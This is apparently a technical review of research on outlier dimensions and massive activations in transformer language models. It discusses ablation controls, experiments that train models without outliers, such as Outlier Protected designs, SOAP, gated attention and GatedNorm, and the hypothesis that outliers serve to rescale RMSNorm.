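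Their control matches number and type but not magnitude. Matching all three is difficult for an outlier dimension. Zeroing hundreds of ordinary coordinates would remove too much information. Subtracting 20 from one ordinary coordinate would match the size of the change from zeroing a coordinate of 20, but it would create a new outlier and increase LayerNorm's divisor, whereas zeroing the original outlier decreases it.

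A simpler option is to use the outlier dimension as its own control. If its average is $m$, researchers could set it to $m$, 0 and $2m$ in separate but otherwise identical runs. Harm at $m$ would mean that the lost variation matters. Because 0 and $2m$ are equally far from the average, similar extra harm from both would suggest that a large departure from the average is itself harmful. If 0 did much more harm than $2m$, the missing constant or the smaller divisor would be a better explanation.

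Replacing a dimension with its average can give misleading results in models where the same dimension also has a massive activation. If a dimension has a value of 1,000 at the first token and 10 at the other 2,047, its average is about 10.5. Using that average everywhere would leave most tokens almost unchanged but remove the massive activation, and the resulting collapse would look like evidence that the variation in the outlier dimension matters. Using separate averages for the first token and the rest, as in Owen and colleagues' study, would mostly solve this problem.

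None of the main studies of outlier dimensions used a control matched for the size of the change:

| Study | Basis for choosing the dimensions | Value put in | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT | LayerNorm parameters | Zero | Same number of random dimensions; also the largest parameters anywhere |
| Puccetti and colleagues | LayerNorm parameters and damage | Zero | Same number of random dimensions |
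| Dettmers and colleagues | Size of the values | Zero | Seven random dimensions |
| Macocco and colleagues | Size of the values in the last layer | Zero | Same number of random dimensions |
| Roh and colleagues | Damage | Zero | Every other dimension, one at a time |
| Raman and colleagues, gains | Distance from the average gain | Probably the average gain | Same number of random channels |

Kovaleva and colleagues' test of the largest parameters comes closest, despite its probable overlap with the outlier dimensions.

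Neither BERT study appears to have tried mean ablation, which would replace dimensions 308 and 381 with their own averages. This would be easy to do by setting each dimension's gain to zero and its bias to the dimension's average output. The massive-activation results suggest that much of the damage might then disappear. But Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the values in these two dimensions varies with token frequency, so mean ablation would still remove some information.

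## Does a language model need outlier dimensions at all?

A language model probably doesn't need outlier dimensions, although many trained models depend on the ones they have. A network's weights adapt to one another during training, so zeroing a dimension can ruin one network even if an equally good network could do without it. Ablation therefore shows only whether a trained model depends on a dimension. To find out whether language models need outliers at all, researchers have to train models without them and compare their quality with that of ordinary models. In the published comparisons, which go up to 7 billion parameters, models without outliers can predict text about as well as ordinary ones.

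### Removing the dimensions before fine-tuning

In an experiment that falls between these two tests, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed dimensions 308 and 381 in a pretrained BERT-base and then fine-tuned the model, so that the other weights could adapt. The nine GLUE scores in their table (MNLI has two test sets) fell by about 1.5 points on average, although the text gives 1.1. CoLA fell the most, by 2.9 points. When they zeroed the same dimensions after fine-tuning, the average drop was about 22 points. Zeroing ten random dimensions before fine-tuning made almost no difference.

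Differences this small are hard to interpret because a single score can easily move by a few points by chance. The RTE score, for example, fell by 5.1 points without dimension 308, rose by 4.0 without 381, and fell by 0.7 without both. But all nine scores fell when both dimensions were missing, which suggests that removing them does hurt performance a little. Puccetti and colleagues say that BERT recovers without any negative effects, which is slightly too strong.

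On STS-B, fine-tuning was too short to rebuild the two dimensions, even if the zeroed gains and biases were free to change (the paper doesn't mention holding them at zero). Training on about 5,700 examples for four epochs with a batch size of 64 takes about 360 steps. At the learning rate of 0.00005, the usual Adam optimizer could move a parameter by roughly 0.02 in total, while a typical gain in BERT-base is about 0.8. BERT still kept nearly all of its STS-B score, so the rest of the network must have adapted.

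GLUE scores are a weak test of recovery, though. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that BERT can learn these tasks fairly well even without pretraining. The experiment shows that a BERT classifier doesn't need dimensions 308 and 381, but not that BERT could recover its ability to predict masked words without them. Continuing the pretraining with both dimensions held at zero would have tested that.

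### Similar accuracy, different dependence

To test whether token frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights, for 327,500 steps each, on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence. The second model's text had one only at the end of each 256-token sequence, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third model's text had a separator after every sentence, but the researchers also replaced many common tokens with random rare ones.

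They then fine-tuned the models on MNLI and zeroed one outlier dimension at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the zeroed dimension in brackets.

| Training text | Intact | Most damaging outlier zeroed | Other outlier zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 (378) | 78.8 (281) |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 (378) | No clear effect (281) |
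| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 (362) | 75.8 (353) |

The first two models are almost equally accurate, but zeroing dimension 378 lowers the first model's accuracy by 12.7 points and the second's by 31.8. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on its worst outlier. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one outlier relies on it more. They don't report a result for zeroing both 378 and 281 in the first model, so the two models' total dependence on outliers could be closer than it looks. In BERT-base, zeroing both outliers usually did far more damage than zeroing either one.

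The third model loses only 2.4 points, so it comes close to being a BERT that doesn't depend on outliers. But it is 2.8 points less accurate than the first when intact, and Puccetti and colleagues caution that its weaker dependence could partly reflect its lower quality. They conclude that token frequency contributes to the outlier effect, and that the separator is partly responsible for this. The second model fits that conclusion poorly, since it saw far fewer separators but suffered the most damage. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since there was only one model per type of text.

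Late in training, a model's dependence on an outlier dimension can also change without a matching change in its quality. Puccetti and colleagues examined checkpoints of a BERT-base model and found that the damage from removing dimension 218 grew until about step 1 million, when the intact model reached 83.5% on MNLI. Over the next million steps, the intact model improved by only about one point, while accuracy without dimension 218 rose slowly, with large swings between neighboring checkpoints. The swings remained when the researchers gave every classifier the same starting weights, so they probably come from the pretrained model.

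The large values can also move between dimensions during training. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked newer models and found that early spikes drift from one dimension to another, until about step 5,400 in their example. Later in training, they settle in a small fixed set of dimensions.

### Training without outliers

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, built GPT-type models that largely avoid outlier dimensions. They measured outliers by kurtosis:

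$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2},$$

where $s_j$ is the root mean square of coordinate $j$ over many tokens. The result is 1 if all $d$ coordinates are equally large and approaches $d$ if one coordinate dominates.

The "Outlier Protected" design removes the LayerNorms before the attention and feed-forward sublayers. To keep training stable, it multiplies each sublayer's output by a constant below 1 and usually normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. On a collection of books, the design had a perplexity of 18.9 at 100 million parameters, compared with 19.1 for a standard pre-LN model. The two designs tied at 320 million parameters (16.2) and 1.2 billion (13.9).

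At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's average kurtosis exceeded 600, while the new design's stayed below 10 with about the same loss. That run used only 6 billion tokens, which is very few for a model of this size. The new design also closely matched the standard model's loss in a 1.2-billion-parameter run on about 90 billion tokens.

Changing the optimizer worked even with the standard architecture. Adam gives every weight its own step size, based on that weight's past gradients. SOAP does something similar after rotating the coordinates, so it doesn't favor the model's own coordinates. The next table compares four models with 125 million parameters, trained with the same maximum learning rate:

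| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-LN | AdamW (a form of Adam) | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| Standard pre-LN | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 |

The model with almost no outliers has the best perplexity. This is strong evidence that small GPT-type models don't need outlier dimensions.

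*S2D* (2026) concludes more broadly from results like these that extreme magnitudes are artifacts of the optimizer and serve no necessary function. Part of its evidence is that models trained in a rotated coordinate system have no outliers and perform no worse. However, a rotation could spread a large value over many coordinates without removing it.

Suppose a hidden state has 768 coordinates with ordinary values of about 1, plus a component of length 50 in one fixed direction. If that direction is a single coordinate, the kurtosis is about 450. If it is spread evenly over all the coordinates, each gets only about 1.8 and the kurtosis is 1. RMSNorm divides by nearly the same number in both cases because the vector has the same length. Zeroing any one coordinate of the second vector would do almost nothing, even if the model needed the large component as a whole. Low kurtosis therefore shows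 that a model can work without outlier dimensions, but the model could still have a dominant direction that serves the same purpose.

*TWEO* (2025) also calls extreme outliers an artifact, because the alignment between a network's weight matrices and its input predicts them. In one example, the predicted value is 884 and the actual value is 880. This explains how the weights produce the outlier, but not whether training arrived at those weights because a large value was useful.

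### Giving attention its own volume control

If outliers do a useful job, a model with another way of doing that job should not produce them. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five versions of GPT-2, each trained for 50,000 steps. The outliers it studied are values more than 1,000 times the average, found mainly at first tokens and punctuation, so they are massive activations rather than outlier dimensions.

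The first version was standard. The second added a learned constant to the attention output, and the third added a learned vector whose strength depended on the text. The fourth gave each attention head an extra learned key and value, so that the weights on real tokens could sum to less than one. The fifth multiplied the attention output by a factor computed from the input:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = S_c(x)\cdot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

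Only the fourth and fifth versions avoided outliers. Both can scale down an attention head's output, while the second and third can only add to it. This counts against the idea that massive activations are needed only as constant biases. The fifth version had a perplexity of 26.95 on WikiText, compared with 27.24 for the standard model, and needed less than 0.1% more parameters. It learned faster than the standard model at first but ended with a similar validation loss.

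Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, studied a design that adds a second softmax, which decides how much each earlier layer contributes to the current one. Like attention weights, these contributions must sum to one. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average kurtosis, which is higher when outliers are more extreme, was about 3 in the ordinary model and mostly between 50 and 70 with the second softmax. Letting both softmaxes assign weight to "nothing" and adding a further link between them reduced average kurtosis by about 96% across three models. Outliers therefore became more extreme when the model had to distribute a fixed total, and mostly disappeared once that requirement was removed.

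### The rescaling hypothesis

In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues extended this argument from attention to outlier dimensions. They hypothesized that a large coordinate is useful because it increases the divisor in RMSNorm and so shrinks all the other coordinates, an effect they called "outlier-driven rescaling". They tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and varying how easily a model could produce outliers or rescale without them.

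Some of the models used gated attention, which multiplies attention outputs by learned factors between 0 and 1 and so weakens massive activations. Others replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which squashes each coordinate separately, so that no coordinate can change the scale of another. GatedNorm keeps RMSNorm but multiplies its output by a gate $g(y)$ computed from that output:

$$y' = g(y)\odot y, \qquad y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x),$$

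where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and each entry of $g(y)$ is between 0 and 1. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number just before RMSNorm.

| Change to the model | Largest value in the hidden state | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values clipped at 100 or 10 | – | Training failed |
| DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
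| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and DyT | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention and DyT with a gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The PreAffine result supports the hypothesis most directly. The large values in the hidden state shrank, but the model learned to amplify certain dimensions just before the normalization. In one case, PreAffine multiplied dimension 1326 by up to 7.19, and the RMSNorm gain then cut it to 0.06 of its normalized value. Since the model enlarges this dimension before the division and nearly removes it afterwards, the dimension can have little use except to change the divisor.

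Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that multiplies the whole vector by a single number. It reduced the outliers about as much as GatedNorm did, but its loss was close to the baseline's. This fits the hypothesis well, because such a gate can only rescale. The result also suggests that GatedNorm's lower loss comes from adjusting each coordinate separately, not from the absence of outliers.

The clipping results are weaker evidence that outlier dimensions are needed. Without gated attention, clipping also removes massive activations, which could explain why training failed. With gated attention, limiting every value to 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, or about 0.3% in perplexity, so a model trained with this limit from the start has almost no need for outliers above 10. By comparison, zeroing BERT-base's two outliers after training raised its loss by 2.23.

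Even a limit of 10 doesn't rule out rescaling, because RMSNorm depends on relative sizes. In a vector with 2,048 coordinates, a single value of 10 would make the divisor about 2.4 times as large if the other values were about 0.1. The paper reports the largest absolute values for these runs, not their size relative to the rest. Many of the differences in loss are also only a few thousandths, and the paper gives no spread across repeated runs.

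The evidence from DyT is mixed. It raised the loss by about 0.25, but it trained successfully only at about a ninth of the normal learning rate. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) reports that earlier work found DyT matches RMSNorm in models above 34 billion parameters but does worse in smaller ones, so the poor result at 2 billion may be due to the difficulty of training small DyT models. He and colleagues also removed most normalization without a comparable rise in loss, though their design controlled attention in another way. DyT improved greatly when Qiu and colleagues added gates, which suggests that a model needs some way to rescale but not necessarily normalization or outliers.

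GatedNorm also worked in a larger model with 24.6 billion parameters, of which only a fraction are active for each token. After 500 billion tokens, the average score on eleven tests was 54.8 with GatedNorm and 52.7 without it. Nearly 40% of that gain came from one mathematics test, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7.

It is unclear how far the hypothesis applies to BERT. Dimension 308 has large gains in several layers, so it can also affect later sublayers directly. Zeroing dimension 381 would probably rescale the other dimensions very little. Qiu and colleagues compare BERT's outliers mainly to massive activations and leave open why rescaling helps a model learn.

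Later work hasn't settled whether models need outlier dimensions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that small models with a separate, protected part of the hidden state for the answer rebuild their outlier in that part, and takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) finds support in training dynamics for the view that the optimizer aligns outliers with single coordinates. These findings are compatible, because a large component could be useful even if Adam is the reason it ends up in one dimension.

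### What ablation would then measure

If an outlier dimension serves to rescale the others, their growth after ablation is part of the result and not only a confound. Freezing the normalization divisors would then remove the effect that the researchers want to find. Suppose that zeroing a dimension raises the loss by 1.0 normally but by only 0.1 with the divisors frozen. Under the rescaling hypothesis, the smaller increase would mean that the model uses the dimension almost entirely to set the scale, not that the dimension hardly matters.

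But damage from rescaling wouldn't prove that the dimension has this function. Any large value affects the divisor, and later weights adapt to the resulting scale whether or not that scale is useful. It matters whether the scale varies between tokens. If the outlier's own gain is near zero, and zeroing the outlier makes the other coordinates 1.23 times as large at every token, then dividing their gains by 1.23 would restore the original output without retraining. In that case, the outlier was doing nothing that the gains couldn't do.

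If the factor is 1.23 at one token and 2.06 at another, no fixed set of gains can replace the outlier. Dividing by 1.6 at both tokens would leave the first token's values 23% too small and the second's 29% too large. The outlier dimension would then control how strongly each token's other values reach the next sublayer, and ablating it would remove that control. In BERT-base, the values of dimensions 308 and 381 vary with token frequency in some layers, so the divisor probably does too, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

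Ablating dimensions after training would also miss a function that matters only during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations could protect tokens that would otherwise receive very large gradients. In a pre-LN model, normalization limits the direct influence of a very long vector on each sublayer's output. But RMSNorm also divides the gradient flowing back through it by the vector's root mean square, so a larger vector receives a smaller gradient.

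*DINOv3* (2025), a report on Meta's vision models, describes results consistent with outlier dimensions being useful mainly during training. Its 7-billion-parameter model developed outlier dimensions that grew throughout training. Penalizing large values in these dimensions during training made the model worse, but removing the dimensions from the finished model barely changed its performance. The penalty may have done harm in some other way, so this doesn't prove that training needed the outliers. Still, ablating them only in the finished model would have made them look useless.
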